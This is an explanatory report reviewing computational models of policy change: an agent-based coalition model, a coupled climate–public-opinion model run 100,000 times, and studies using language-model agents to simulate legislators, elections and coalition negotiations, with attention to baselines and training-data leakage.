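A few actors accumulated most of the political capital, and some stayed near the centre of the network for long periods. The authors found this stability surprising. Much of the inequality comes from the formula, because centrality depends on rank and somebody must always rank first. If every actor had the same capability and support, the most central fifth would still hold about 47 per cent of all political capital at any moment, and the least central half about 18 per cent. It is more interesting that the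 same actors often stayed at the top, because the formula does not determine which ones are there. But the starting network gave some of them an advantage, and political capital helps an actor keep its position.

Individual actors' political capital also sometimes jumped sharply. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that influential actors seize windows of opportunity instead of exerting constant influence. The jumps can also be explained more simply by the formula. Suppose an actor has five neighbours, each 0.02 away, which gives it a support of 0.23. If it gains a sixth neighbour who is 0.5 away, the average distance rises to 0.1 and support to 0.97, so a single link to an opponent more than quadruples the actor's political capital. Such a contact could be an opportunity in real politics, but the model has no elections, proposals or deadlines that would make it one.

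The 2022 paper also simulated a focusing event. For 200 steps, starting at step 1,000 of a 2,000-step run, every actor was active at every step and the limit for persuasion rose from 0.1 to 0.2. If a full run represents six to 36 months, the event lasted between about two and a half weeks and three and a half months. Opinions converged faster than in a run with the same random seed but no event. The coalitions kept reshuffling after the event ended, and eventually all the actors agreed.

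Part of this effect follows from the settings. If three coalitions have opinions at 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5, and the limit is 0.1, no member of one coalition can persuade a member of another. When the limit is 0.2, members of adjacent coalitions can persuade each other, so the groups will tend to merge. Anyone who assumes that a disaster makes people listen to more distant opinions has therefore assumed much of the agreement that follows. According to the paper, more activity alone seems insufficient to explain sudden change. Disasters also do not always widen the range of opinions people will listen to, as the dispute over vaccine patents during COVID-19 suggests.

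The article is unclear about this setting. The main text describes a wider range of acceptable opinions, but a figure caption refers to a higher "convergence parameter", which in models of this kind usually means how far an opinion moves after each successful attempt. Anyone rebuilding the program would need to find out which of the two changed.

The authors concluded that their main hypothesis held only in part. Clusters and periods of stability appeared on their own, but sudden change required an outside shock. They considered the hypothesis about policy entrepreneurs confirmed, which is generous because Kingdon's entrepreneur joins a proposal to a problem, and the actors in this model have only opinions. The actors who moved between coalitions resemble brokers, who help opposing sides reach a compromise.

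### What a model without data can show

Stauffer and colleagues used no data and said that they had not validated the model. They call it a "consistency proof", meaning that it shows what does and does not follow from their assumptions. If those assumptions are justified, the model offers a sufficient explanation for a pattern, but this may not be the right explanation because different processes can produce the same pattern (equifinality).

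This is a reasonable aim, and Schelling's model of segregation made a similar kind of contribution. But "proof" is a strong word for the results of one program, because different rules based on the same four theories might produce different results, as happened with the garbage can model. Building the model does make its assumptions easier to criticize, including the one that gives a united coalition no support.

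The partial failure of the main hypothesis is the most useful result. It suggests that bounded rationality, a network and political capital are not enough to produce sudden change, at least under these rules. Unlike the threshold simulation of budgets, the 2022 model does not let unanswered pressure build up. Its actors also face only one problem, so they cannot neglect it for years while attending to others, as actors do in punctuated equilibrium theory. The result is therefore weak evidence against that theory. The paper proposes adding more issues and letting attention move between them, which would allow a better test.

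The model also contains no policies. No rule determines when a shared opinion becomes a law, and the authors list elections and voting procedures among the possible extensions. In practice, agreement and policy change often occur without each other. A government with a narrow majority can pass a major law against strong opposition, and officials who all agree that a problem is serious may still do nothing. The model has no equivalent of a yearly budget change either, so its output cannot be compared directly with the fat-tailed distributions that punctuated equilibrium researchers have found.

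The model's movement towards consensus is another difficulty, because the advocacy coalition framework describes disputes that last a decade or more. The authors left out any force that would drive coalitions apart, such as the tendency to exaggerate an opponent's malice, and note that they therefore could not expect the model to show polarization. The problem matters less over 36 months than over ten years.

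Gerrits had already raised a more general objection in 2009. He used David Byrne's distinction between closed systems, in which everything follows from a fixed set of variables, and societies, in which the variables themselves can change. Simple rules can make simulated birds flock, but this does not mean that politicians behave the same way. The 2022 model is a closed system in this sense, with a fixed population, a single problem and one unchanging formula for success. The paper acknowledges that the fixed formula is a strong assumption. The model also lacks a central government, the feature that Cairney and Geyer thought made emergence in politics different from emergence in biology. Gerrits did not reject modelling, though. He and Marks built one of the two models that Stauffer and colleagues describe as empirically validated.

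Testing the 2022 model would require evidence, perhaps from public debates, of how real actors change their minds and their contacts. In *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Policy Debates*, Leifeld and Brandenberger (2019) explain how coalitions form and survive by the ways actors adopt policy beliefs from one another. Researchers could check whether actors adopt beliefs mainly from people with similar views, as the 2022 model assumes, and whether well-connected actors with some opponents among their contacts are the most persuasive.

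### The comparison with conflict research and the hopes for the field

Stauffer and colleagues compare their model to early formal work on armed conflict, which also expressed basic assumptions mathematically before anyone could test them fully. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers found that the frequency and severity of wars follow a power law. Other scholars separately developed theories of why wars begin. Computer models of lower-level behaviour have only recently reproduced the overall pattern and passed empirical tests. Stauffer and colleagues see policy research as being at an earlier stage of the same process. It has a known pattern in public budgets and theories of individual behaviour, but little to connect the two.

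The analogy is a fair reason to be patient with a simple first model. It also shows how long the work may take, since conflict researchers needed more than half a century to connect the pattern with its causes.

The authors hoped that computational work would make three contributions:

- It could connect the behaviour of individuals with patterns in policy, and test specific propositions about that connection.
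- It could compare ways of bringing about policy change, such as supplying more information, helping officials process it, altering who is in contact with whom, or changing the rules and rewards.
- It could guide reforms of policymaking itself, for example to divide power better or widen participation.

The 2022 model begins to connect individuals with patterns, but it can't yet support advice on influence or reform. Any conclusion that officials gain influence by mixing with people who disagree with them would rest on the shape of the model's support function, not on observations of officials.

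The article also argued that, to make progress, the field would need historians, philosophers and political scientists to supply questions and knowledge of real cases, and social science students to learn computational methods. It recommended publishing the results in well-known policy journals, though it appeared in a complexity journal itself.

### What the authors and the institute did next

In an account of its first year, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance called the model a technical, hypothesis-driven contribution that was "not meant to be directly useful for policymakers". The model's purpose was to record what the institute had learned and help others do further research. The founders had also submitted their work to peer review to gain confidence in their approach and make their field more legitimate.

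They decided not to build an in-house research team unless they received far more money than they expected and could hire a highly qualified leader. They believed they were better at bringing policymakers and academics together, and thought it could be valuable for someone else to take their research interests further. They turned to *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report by the United Nations secretary-general, and considered 17 of its 69 proposals directly relevant to longtermist goals.

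The institute has since narrowed its focus from catastrophic risks in general to AI governance, according to the EA Forum's profile, *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. It now researches international AI governance and trains diplomats and civil servants, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. Mengesha later wrote a 2026 paper on preparedness for AI.

The 2022 model seems to have no published extension, but similar ideas have developed separately. *Co-evolving networks for opinion and social dynamics in agent-based models* (2024) presents a model in which agents move through a social space and change their opinions, with each process affecting the other. This model also produces temporary clusters, and the paper focuses on how they behave before the system settles down. It compares the model with data on political identity and opinions about government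 from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of the American public. The 2022 model has not had a comparable test, and it would need a different kind of evidence, because surveys of the general public can't show how ministers, officials and lobbyists influence one another.

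## A climate model in which policy responds to public opinion

Unlike the co-evolving network model of 2022, a climate model that appeared in *Nature* two months earlier has a rule for turning a shared opinion into a law. In *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022) linked public opinion, climate policy, the cost of technology, emissions and temperature in one program. They ran it 100,000 times with different settings to get a distribution of possible policy paths and estimate how likely each kind was.

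### Policy as an output

In most climate models, a researcher chooses a pathway for future emissions and the model calculates the resulting warming. Models of the energy system often start from a limit, such as 2°C of warming, and find the cheapest mix of technologies that stays within it. Frances Moore, a climate economist and the lead author, explains in the Resources interview *Fitting Behavior and Politics into Climate Models, with Fran Moore* that policy comes from outside both kinds of model. As a result, neither can show which pathways are more likely.

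Some economic models calculate policy. The best known is DICE, which William Nordhaus developed in 1992. It finds the carbon price that would maximize welfare, as though one planner could set that price for the whole world. In a podcast interview with the law professor Mike Livermore (UVA Law, 2022), Moore pointed out that no such planner exists. Carbon prices in the 2022 model come from a simplified political process rather than from optimization.

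Moore's practical reason for wanting probabilities was to help people plan for adaptation. People who plan for floods or heat over the next 50 years have to decide how much warming to prepare for, and scenarios without likelihoods give them little help.

### Six parts and their feedbacks

The team collected evidence of feedbacks at a four-day workshop and from research in psychology, political science, law, economics and engineering. Moore (2022), in *How to model society’s response to climate change*, describes six parts:

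- **Cognition** covers how people perceive climate change through the weather.
- **Opinion** tracks how much of the public supports or opposes climate policy.
- **Adoption** tracks how many people change their own behaviour, for example by buying an electric car.
- **Policy** turns opinion into measures such as a carbon tax or a subsidy.
- **Emissions** calculates how far emissions fall below a path with no climate policy, which would lead to 3.9°C of warming by 2100.
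- **Climate** converts emissions into temperature with a few simple equations for the atmosphere and the ocean.

Moore counts eight feedbacks between these parts. The account in Skeptical Science's *New study offers a glimmer of hope for climate solutions success* groups them into seven:

| Feedback | How it works | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Social conformity | People move towards the opinions and habits common around them | Slows a change while it is rare and speeds it up once it is common |
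| Perception of climate change | Warming raises support for policies that limit warming | Dampens warming |
| Credibility | Advocates who change their own behaviour persuade more people | Strengthens change |
| Expressive force of law | A new law alters what people consider normal | Strengthens change |
| Political interests | A policy builds up industries that lobby for it and provokes those it harms | Either |
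| Falling costs | Installing a technology makes the next installation cheaper | Strengthens change |
| Temperature and emissions | Warming slows the economy and alters energy use, cutting emissions by about 3 per cent per degree | Dampens warming slightly |

Two biases weaken the perception feedback. One is a shifting baseline, in which people compare this year's weather with recent years rather than the distant past. Larson, Keys and colleagues (2026) reran the model in *Climate variability introduces uncertainty into future emissions pathways* and describe this baseline as a weighted average of the previous eight years. If the world warms by a steady 0.025°C a year, after 20 years it is 0.5°C warmer than at the start, but only about 0.11°C warmer than a plain average of the previous eight years. An ordinary cool year could easily hide a difference that small.

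The other bias is that people give more weight to weather that fits their views, such as warm years for supporters of climate policy and cool years for opponents. Moore told Resources that the two biases together can sustain opposition to climate policy for a long time, even if weather affects opinion, which is not well established.

### How support becomes policy

In the model, policy responds to the balance of opinion, and the response depends on "status quo bias", the tendency of institutions to keep things as they are. According to Larson and colleagues, when this bias is strong, policy hardly changes until the majority is large.

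To illustrate the effect with an invented example, suppose that everyone either supports or opposes a carbon price, and let *m* be the share of supporters minus the share of opponents. A responsive government raises the price each year by $10 × *m* per tonne. An unresponsive one raises it by $10 × *m*³. Jones and Baumgartner used the same cube to represent friction in budgets. Suppose also that every $10 added to the price moves 2 per cent of the public from opposition to support, which represents the expressive force of law.

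With 60 per cent support, *m* is 0.2, so the responsive government adds $2 in the first year. This converts 0.4 per cent of the public and raises *m* to 0.208, so the second increase is $2.08. The loop continues in the same way for 20 years:

| Government | Support at start | First increase | Price added after 20 years | Support after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 60% | $2.00 | $60 | 72% |
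| Unresponsive | 60% | $0.08 | $1.70 | 60% |
| Unresponsive | 80% | $2.16 | $76 | 95% |

Without the expressive force of law, the responsive government would have added $40 instead of $60. The unresponsive government does almost nothing with a 60 per cent majority, but with an 80 per cent majority it reaches a higher price than the responsive government that started with 60 per cent.

The published model has more delays than this. Larson and colleagues explain that persuasion takes years, and that a policy's emissions cuts persist but gradually fade as power stations and other equipment wear out. A change in opinion can therefore affect emissions long after its cause has passed.

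### What came from data and what came from ranges

The team took the starting level of support, 71 per cent, from Pew Research Center surveys. For the fall in technology costs, they could use many published estimates based on past prices. For settings such as how strongly the weather affects opinion, Moore told Resources, "there really is no data".

The team drew values for the uncertain settings from ranges, informed by published research where any existed. They then ran the opinion and policy parts of the model over past years and compared the results with surveys and carbon prices from several rich countries. Combinations of values that fitted these data better received more weight in the main runs. A separate calibration used a study of how Sweden's carbon price had affected its emissions.

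The model's fit to past surveys and prices is only calibration, and Moore considers another match more striking. In the most common group of runs, emissions in 2030 and 2050 were very close to earlier estimates of what countries had pledged under the Paris Agreement, although the team had not used the pledges to design or calibrate the model. This is somewhat reassuring, but it compares the model with promises rather than outcomes. The governments that made them also faced much the same public opinion and carbon prices that the team had used for calibration, so the two estimates are not entirely independent.

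### The 100,000 runs

The team grouped runs with similar policy and emissions paths into five clusters. The table combines Moore's figures with the rounded ones that Skeptical Science reports.

| Cluster | Share of runs | Warming by 2100 | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48% | 2.3°C | Policy strengthens over two decades, emissions peak in the 2030s and reach net zero by about 2080 |
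| Aggressive action | Over a quarter | Below 2°C | Governments act strongly enough to meet the Paris target |
| Technical challenges | Almost a fifth | About 3°C | Policy resembles the modal path, but clean technology stays expensive |
| Delayed recognition, and little and late | About 5% together | About 3 to 3.5°C | Governments do less |

More than 90 per cent of all runs ended with warming of between 1.8 and 3.0°C. The settings that mattered most were the spread of opinion, the biases in how people perceive the weather, the responsiveness of political institutions, and the cost and effectiveness of clean technology. The technical challenges cluster has ambitious policies similar to those of the modal path, but ends about 0.7°C warmer because costs fall more slowly.

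Skeptical Science reported that the Paris targets remained within reach in about three-quarters of the model's runs, while Moore wrote that they were largely out of reach on the current trajectory. The three-quarters figure adds the runs in the modal path to those in the aggressive action cluster, on the assumption that people will remove about 750 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air by 2100. The model does not simulate this removal.

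### Tipping points

In UC Davis' *How Politics, Society and Tech Shape the Path of Climate Change*, Moore says that small changes in public support or political responsiveness can sometimes trigger "a cascade of feedbacks that result in a tipping point". The invented example above shows a mild version of this, in which an unresponsive government adds less than $2 to the price over 20 years if support starts at 60 per cent, about $10 if it starts at 67.5 per cent, and $76 if it starts at 80 per cent.

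The team looked in particular at individual behaviour. One person who eats less meat has almost no effect on emissions, but may become a more persuasive advocate of climate policy. In some runs, opinion tipped and policy followed only if supporters were willing to make sacrifices in their own lives. Moore told Resources that this was possible but not common, and did not want to overemphasize it.

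The evidence for tipping is strongest for technology. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have all become much cheaper as their use has grown. If each doubling of installed capacity cuts costs by 20 per cent, for example, three doublings cut them almost in half. Single sectors in single countries have also changed quickly, and Moore cites the fall of coal power in Britain and the dominance of electric cars in Norwegian sales. Moore acknowledges that meeting the Paris targets would require faster change than anything in the global record, so the model's global tipping points have no historical precedent.

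### Objections and replies

The model has one public and one government for the whole world, which Larson and colleagues list among its main simplifications. This can affect the price. Under the invented rule for an unresponsive government, the price rises by $0.64 in the first year if support is 70 per cent everywhere. If support is 90 per cent in half the world and 50 per cent in the other half, the average is still 70 per cent, but the price rises by $5.12 in one half and not at all in the other. The average increase is then $2.56, four times as much. The model also leaves out bargaining between countries and the influence of one country's policy on another's. Moore planned to add both, along with a better account of politics.

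The evidence for the expressive force of law is weak. Livermore told Moore that attitudes and laws often change together because of wider social movements, so the effect of the law is nearly impossible to isolate. Experiments in which people are told about a court ruling have given mixed results, and opinion sometimes moves against the ruling. Moore agreed that *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision on abortion in the United States, may be an example of such a backlash. The team therefore varied the strength of this feedback, setting it to zero in some runs. If it made little difference to emissions, climate researchers could work on something else. This is a sensible way to treat an uncertain effect, but a range that stops at zero would still leave out the backlash.

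Skeptical Science lists other feedbacks that the model may lack. Higher energy prices could turn people against climate policy, and scarcer resources could encourage nationalism. The climate scientist Drew Shindell mentions that news coverage of battery fires in electric cars could reduce support, even though these fires are much rarer than fires in petrol cars. All three feedbacks would slow policy, so leaving them out probably makes the results too optimistic. Leaving out carbon removal has the opposite effect. The team also used a single climate model, and Moore accepts that uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions could widen the temperature range at both ends.

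The percentages depend on the ranges the team chose. In the invented example, suppose starting support is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent. The unresponsive government then adds at least $10 to the price over 20 years in about 62 per cent of runs. If the range is instead 50 to 70 per cent, the same rule gives about 12 per cent.

Larson and colleagues changed this input in the published model. They thought 71 per cent was too high given other global surveys, so they drew starting support from a distribution centred on 50 per cent. Their median emissions path reaches net zero in 2087, compared with about 2080 for the original modal path. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one is a median of all runs and the other describes a cluster, but they suggest a moderate delay. Despite the lower starting support, most of their runs had a stable majority in favour of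 climate policy by about 2040.

Moore calls the model "highly, highly stylized" and says the long-term data needed to calibrate it properly do not exist. The team ran it 100,000 times to include that uncertainty in the results. The runs account for uncertainty about the settings, but they all use the same equations, so the spread of results does not include the chance that the equations are wrong. The 48 per cent is best read as the share of runs that followed the modal path under these assumptions, not as the probability that the world will follow it. The runs could still help planners find the conditions under which a plan would fail, since that does not require exact probabilities.

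### Later models

Larson and colleagues used the model to study how natural swings in temperature affect the timing of net zero. They compared the runs whose natural conditions in 2025–2034 were in the warmest tenth with those in the coldest tenth. Warm conditions brought net zero forward by about three years, and cold conditions delayed it by about as much. Cool periods generally had a slightly stronger effect, partly because support in the model tends to rise as the world warms, which leaves less room for warm periods to raise it further.

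Other simulations included a volcanic eruption in 2030 as large as Tambora's in 1815. It cooled the land by up to about 1°C. Support for climate policy took roughly five years to recover, and net zero came almost a decade later than in runs without eruptions. The delay is not due to the 2030 eruption alone, because the same temperature records also include eruptions in 2023 and 2046.

Emissions fall more slowly in runs with more variable temperatures, and Larson and colleagues connect this with the fact that many powerful, high-emitting countries lie in regions where temperatures vary more than in the tropics. This conclusion is less secure, because each run applies the weather of one place to a single global public. Testing it would require separate publics, each with its own weather and government.

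Other researchers have modelled the social side differently. In *From Opinion Polarization to Climate Action*, Satheesh Kumar, Josić and colleagues (2025) simulate how climate opinions spread through a network and couple this to the climate. *Revisiting Public Opinion in the Coupled Climate-Social System*, a conference paper from April 2026, replaces the opinion part of the 2022 model with the Receive-Accept-Sample model from political science. In this model, people receive political messages, accept those that fit their existing outlook, and form an opinion from whichever considerations come to mind when asked. Both political messages and the weather would then be able to affect opinion. FRIDA, a larger European model described in WorldTrans' *Model documentation*, also includes people's perception of climate risk, alongside the effects of climate change on farming, energy and finance.

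Several of the newer models are about when public opinion tips. Van den Berghe's master's thesis, *Atmospheric temperature and public support for climate policy* (2026), joins DICE to a simple model in which people copy one another's support for climate policy. Support eventually reaches 100 per cent in every simulation, but warming depends largely on how soon this happens. If support rises quickly, warming stays below 2°C, but if it falls first and tips later, warming is high. Slow social learning and a low limit on how fast policy can change both delay action. The limit represents technical obstacles and slow institutions.

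*Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) has a similar result for a committed minority that tries to overturn a social convention of doing nothing about the climate. When the convention falls strongly affects later temperatures. The researchers present their results as qualitative. They chose settings to make opinion tip in about half of the runs, so that share is not an estimate of the chance that society will tip.

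### Policy since 2022

It is too early to tell from the years since 2022 which cluster the world is in. On the modal path, emissions keep rising until about 2030, miss the Paris pledges for that year, and then fall quickly. Continued growth in emissions up to 2026 would fit this path, but also the clusters with more warming. Van den Berghe notes that current policies and pledges are still not enough to keep warming below 2°C, which is evidence mainly against the aggressive action cluster.

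Policy in individual countries has been less steady than the average paths in the model. In the United States, the Inflation Reduction Act provided large subsidies for clean energy in August 2022, and a law passed in July 2025 ended many of them early. A change of government caused that reversal, but the model has no elections. Reversals in different countries may partly cancel out in a global average, but a reversal in a country with very high emissions might not.

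Recent temperatures allow a more direct test of one part of the model. The years 2023 and 2024 were the warmest on record at the time, and Larson and colleagues expect that such warmth could increase public concern. Researchers could fit the model to surveys up to 2022, enter the temperatures that followed, and check whether support changed as much as the model predicts.

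## Language models playing legislators and parties

In nearly all the models so far, a programmer wrote the rule by which each actor decides. Since about 2024, researchers have also used language models to play the actors. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. To make one act as a legislator, a researcher writes a prompt that usually contains four things:

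- a profile, such as the legislator's party, district, career and past votes
- a memory of what has happened so far, such as earlier speeches in the debate
- the bill, or a summary of it
- instructions on how to play the part and what form the answer should take.

The researcher can then change the profile and ask the same model to play somebody else. Each simulated person is called an agent.

In the 2022 co-evolving network model, an actor could normally persuade only neighbours whose opinions were within 0.1 of its own. Anyone can read, dispute and change that rule. A language model has no such line of code, so nobody can look up how much weight it gives to a legislator's party compared with the district. But it can respond to any bill in ordinary language, so the researcher does not have to reduce the bill to a point on a scale.

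Researchers have given language model agents three tasks. Predicting a vote is the easiest to check because parliaments publish voting records. Predicting a negotiated outcome, such as the text of a coalition agreement, is harder to score. Reproducing the process that leads to a decision, including who persuaded whom, is the hardest to check because few records of it exist. For example, in *Simulating The U.S. Senate* (Baker and Azher, 2024), agents playing members of the Senate Intelligence Committee debated realistically and found bipartisan solutions under certain conditions, but this doesn't show that the real senators would have found them.

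### Predicting votes in Congress

*Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024) simulated 432 members of the United States House of Representatives who served from 2021 onwards. Each agent's profile contained personal details, facts about the district, bills the member had sponsored and 20 past votes. The agent considered a bill as a trustee who uses their own judgement, as a delegate who does what constituents want, and as a follower of the party leaders, then combined the three views into one vote. Agents playing the Speaker, the party leaders and other members with a special role in the bill voted first, and the rest saw those simulated votes before casting their own.

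With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the method predicted 91.8 per cent of votes correctly when only the earliest fifth of the record was available for the profiles, compared with 86.5 per cent for the best conventional program. With three-fifths of the record, the two were nearly equal, at 92.1 and 91.7 per cent. The method may therefore be most useful for new legislators with short records.

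Li and colleagues did not compare these scores with a guess based on party alone, a serious omission for the House. Brookings' *Party Unity Votes in Congress, 1953-2022* (2024) shows that most Democrats opposed most Republicans in 53 per cent of House votes in 2022. Roll Call's *2022 vote studies division hit new high in senate fell in house* (2023) reports that Democrats were unanimous on 70 per cent of those divided votes. Even if they had split almost evenly on the other 30 per cent, a forecaster who knew only the party's side would have been right about 85 per cent of Democrats' choices on these votes. The true figure must be higher, since parties rarely split evenly. The forecaster would still have to work out the party's side in advance, but that is usually easier than predicting 432 people separately.

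### The European Parliament and the F1 score

Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) made comparisons of this kind in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*. They simulated 710 members in 47 important votes from 2024, a total of 27,770 individual decisions. Each member's profile gave their name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group. To describe a proposal without taking a side, the researchers used the speeches of the groups' spokespeople, in random order and with names removed.

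Members voted for the proposal in about 77 per cent of cases, voted against it in 17 per cent and abstained in 6 per cent. A program that always answered "for" would therefore be 77 per cent accurate, but its weighted F1 score would be lower. F1 combines precision, the share of a program's "for" predictions that are right, with recall, the share of real "for" votes that it finds. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). This program's precision is 0.77 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.87 for that answer and zero for the other two. The weighted F1 averages the three scores according to how common each answer is, which gives 0.77 × 0.87, or about 0.67.

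| Method | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Always "for" | 0.666 |
| One vote per group, from Llama 3 70B's reading of the spokesperson's speech | 0.755 |
| One vote per group, from a smaller program trained on older speeches | 0.762 |
| Llama 3 70B playing each member | 0.793 |

The two methods in the middle are close to guessing from party alone, because they give everyone in a group the same vote. Playing each member individually improves on the better of them by only 0.03, although only the simpler methods were told which group each speech came from. Some of the gain also comes from members outside any group. They have no spokesperson, so the simpler methods defaulted to "for".

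A separate test with a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, gave a similar result. Its score was 0.681 when the profile contained only the member's name, 0.722 with the name and national party, and 0.728 with the full profile. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding the party. This agrees with research on the real Parliament, but it also means the simulation adds little information about individual members.

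The best model almost never predicted an abstention. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that real members often abstain for strategic reasons or because their national party and European group disagree, but a simulated member has no career to risk by choosing the wrong side.

### Past votes in the training data

Training-data leakage occurs when a model's training data contain the answer to a question meant to test its foresight. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of asking whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. A model whose training data extend into 2024 may recall what happened instead of predicting it.

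Suppose a researcher tests a model on 100 votes, 60 of which took place before its training data ended. The model correctly predicts 57 of those 60, partly because it had memorised some results, and 30 of the 40 later votes. Its overall accuracy is 87 per cent, but the best estimate of its accuracy on future votes is the 75 per cent it scored on the later ones.

Telling a language model to ignore events after a given date does not reliably stop it from using what it knows about them. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably judge which parts of their knowledge date from after a given day. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measured how such knowledge affects forecasts of company investment. For periods after the training data ended, the forecasts kept some predictive value but lost the part that came from memorized outcomes.

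Li and colleagues tested for leakage by replacing legislators' names and bill numbers with random numbers. Accuracy fell by only one point, to 90.8 per cent. When they swapped the names of legislators with opposing views, it fell to 90.1 per cent. The agents were therefore relying on the profiles more than on the names. But leakage was still possible. If the training data showed that Republicans had opposed a bill, the model could match the bill by its contents and identify the Republicans from their profiles. The profiles also drew on Wikipedia pages from March 2024, which may describe events after some of the votes.

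Kreutner and colleagues made the safer choice of a model whose stated training cutoff was before the first vote they studied, on 16 January 2024. They could not verify the cutoff, and they acknowledge that the training data may include votes on similar proposals. For example, one of their 47 cases is the Artificial Intelligence Act, and the Parliament had already voted on its negotiating position for the act in June 2023. The risk that the training data includes relevant votes is greater for *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025), which has models vote as members of the United Nations Security Council, because its records go back to 1994.

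### A simulated election and parliament

Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026), in *PoliticalSim*, tried to reproduce much more of the policy process, from elections to lobbying. They used four fairly small models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They could switch off parts of the process to see what changed.

In the first stage, agents voted in elections modelled on those of seven countries (Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the United States). Each voter had an income, a religion, a district and often a party they usually supported. Onami and colleagues hid the parties' names but gave voters the previous election's results. The best model, gpt-oss-20b, put the parties in roughly the right order in four countries and identified the largest party in two. Together, the four models identified the largest party in four of 28 attempts,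 and all four were wrong about the United States, which had only two parties to choose from. The researchers did not compare these results with a forecast that simply repeated the previous election's result.

In the second stage, elected agents considered 100 fictional bills, five in each of 20 policy fields. The researchers used a formula to calculate what a bill was worth to each legislator. If *s* is the scale of the bill (1 for the original version), *d* its effect on the district from −2 to 2, and *p* the party's position (1 for support, −1 for opposition), the payoffs are:

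- for a member elected by a district, 0.7*sd* + 0.3*sp* − 0.5*s*²
- for a member elected from a party list, *sp* − 0.5*s*².

Suppose a bill has an effect of 1.5 on a member's district but the party opposes it. The original bill is worth 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.25 to this member. A version cut to 75 per cent is worth 0.28, so the member should prefer it. The original is worth −1.5 to a list member of the same party, who should want to stop it. The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 are assumed, not estimated from real legislators.

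Each bill then went through several steps:

1. A committee of nine told its chair which version they preferred, and the chair stopped the bill or chose a scale from 0.25 to 1.5.
2. Interest groups briefed up to 12 legislators each, and could exaggerate the bill's effects.
3. For more expensive bills, the committee negotiated a budget with the government bureau responsible, over at most five rounds.
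4. Interest groups offered campaign contributions in return for votes.
5. All members stated a position, read eight statements by others, and voted.

Onami and colleagues compared the results with several ideas from political science. The instructions they gave the agents are important for interpreting the matches:

| Pattern | Result in the four models | Instructions to the agents |
|---|---|---|
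| Richer voters favour conservative parties | Yes, in all four | Choose the policies that best suit your economic circumstances |
| With one seat to win, votes gather on about two candidates | Yes, roughly: the equivalent of 1.5 to 2.5 equal candidates | A vote for a hopeless candidate may be wasted |
| List members follow their party | Yes, in 94 to 100 per cent of votes | Follow the party line unless there is an overwhelming reason not to |
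| District members put the district before the party | In 6 to 54 per cent of conflicts | When the two conflict, the district comes first |
| Bureaus seek between one and two times the quantity that is best for the committee | In two of four models | More service and spare money both benefit the bureau |

The party loyalty of list members is unsurprising, since the researchers had asked for it. It is more surprising that district members so often ignored a direct instruction. A real legislator might ignore such an instruction because the party controls promotion, but these agents could not be promoted.

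The voting result is also less clear than it seems, because it looks more like following the crowd than strategic voting. Under proportional representation, few votes are wasted, so voters have much less reason to abandon small parties. The agents still abandoned them after seeing a poll. With Llama 3.1 8B, the equivalent number of equal-sized parties fell from 4.8 to 2.4.

### Switching mechanisms on and off

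Onami and colleagues ran the parliament with one part missing at a time to find out which parts of the process mattered. For each part, the table gives the share of bills enacted with it present minus the share enacted without it, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of bills whose outcome changed, in either direction.

| Part removed | Qwen3 14B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma 4 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Bills changed |
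|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party discipline | −11.6 | 18.0 | 20.1 | −3.0 | 29% |
| District interest | −3.6 | 9.7 | −10.1 | −1.6 | 20% |
| Committee | −6.7 | −20.6 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 18% |
| Interest groups | −0.9 | −5.3 | 1.4 | 11.4 | 17% |
| Bureau | −1.3 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 16% |

They conclude that party discipline and district interests influence legislators most, as theory suggests. But no part has an effect in the same direction in all four models. Party discipline helps bills pass in two models and hinders them in the other two, so the answer to whether weaker parties would pass more laws depends on the model.

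The study does not report how many bills would change outcome if the same parliament were run twice with nothing removed, so the last column has no baseline. Some bills would change, because language models usually involve some chance. If 15 per cent did, chance would account for almost all of the figures for the bureau and the interest groups, and only the figure for party discipline would be clearly larger than chance alone would produce.

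### Tracing a coalition agreement to the parties

Simulated coalition talks can be checked against real outcomes, because coalition partners publish their agreements. *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (2024) collected party statements from several European countries and the agreements that followed, and used agents to simulate the talks. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) also asked which party each clause came from.

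Researchers simulated the negotiations that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The three parties were the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld. Prompts alone tend to produce agents that are too neutral, so the researchers retrained a separate version of Google's Gemma 3 for each party. They first trained each version on answers drawn from its party's manifesto, then used pairs of answers to train it to prefer the party's answer to a neutral or opposing one. During the talks, each party's agent could also look up passages of its manifesto. A broker agent drafted the agreement over four rounds on each of 22 topics.

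A second language model compared every clause in the final text with the manifestos and the parties' opening positions. Averages over three simulations were as follows:

| Origin of the clause | Share of clauses | Fully in the real agreement | Partly in it | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One manifesto, unchanged | 43.7% | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |
| One manifesto, weakened | 13.7% | 4.5% | 42.3% | 53.2% |
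| A combination of several manifestos | 13.7% | 14.2% | 44.7% | 41.1% |
| An opening position, but no manifesto | 6.8% | 5.6% | 35.2% | 59.2% |
| No identifiable source | 22.1% | 4.0% | 20.7% | 75.4% |

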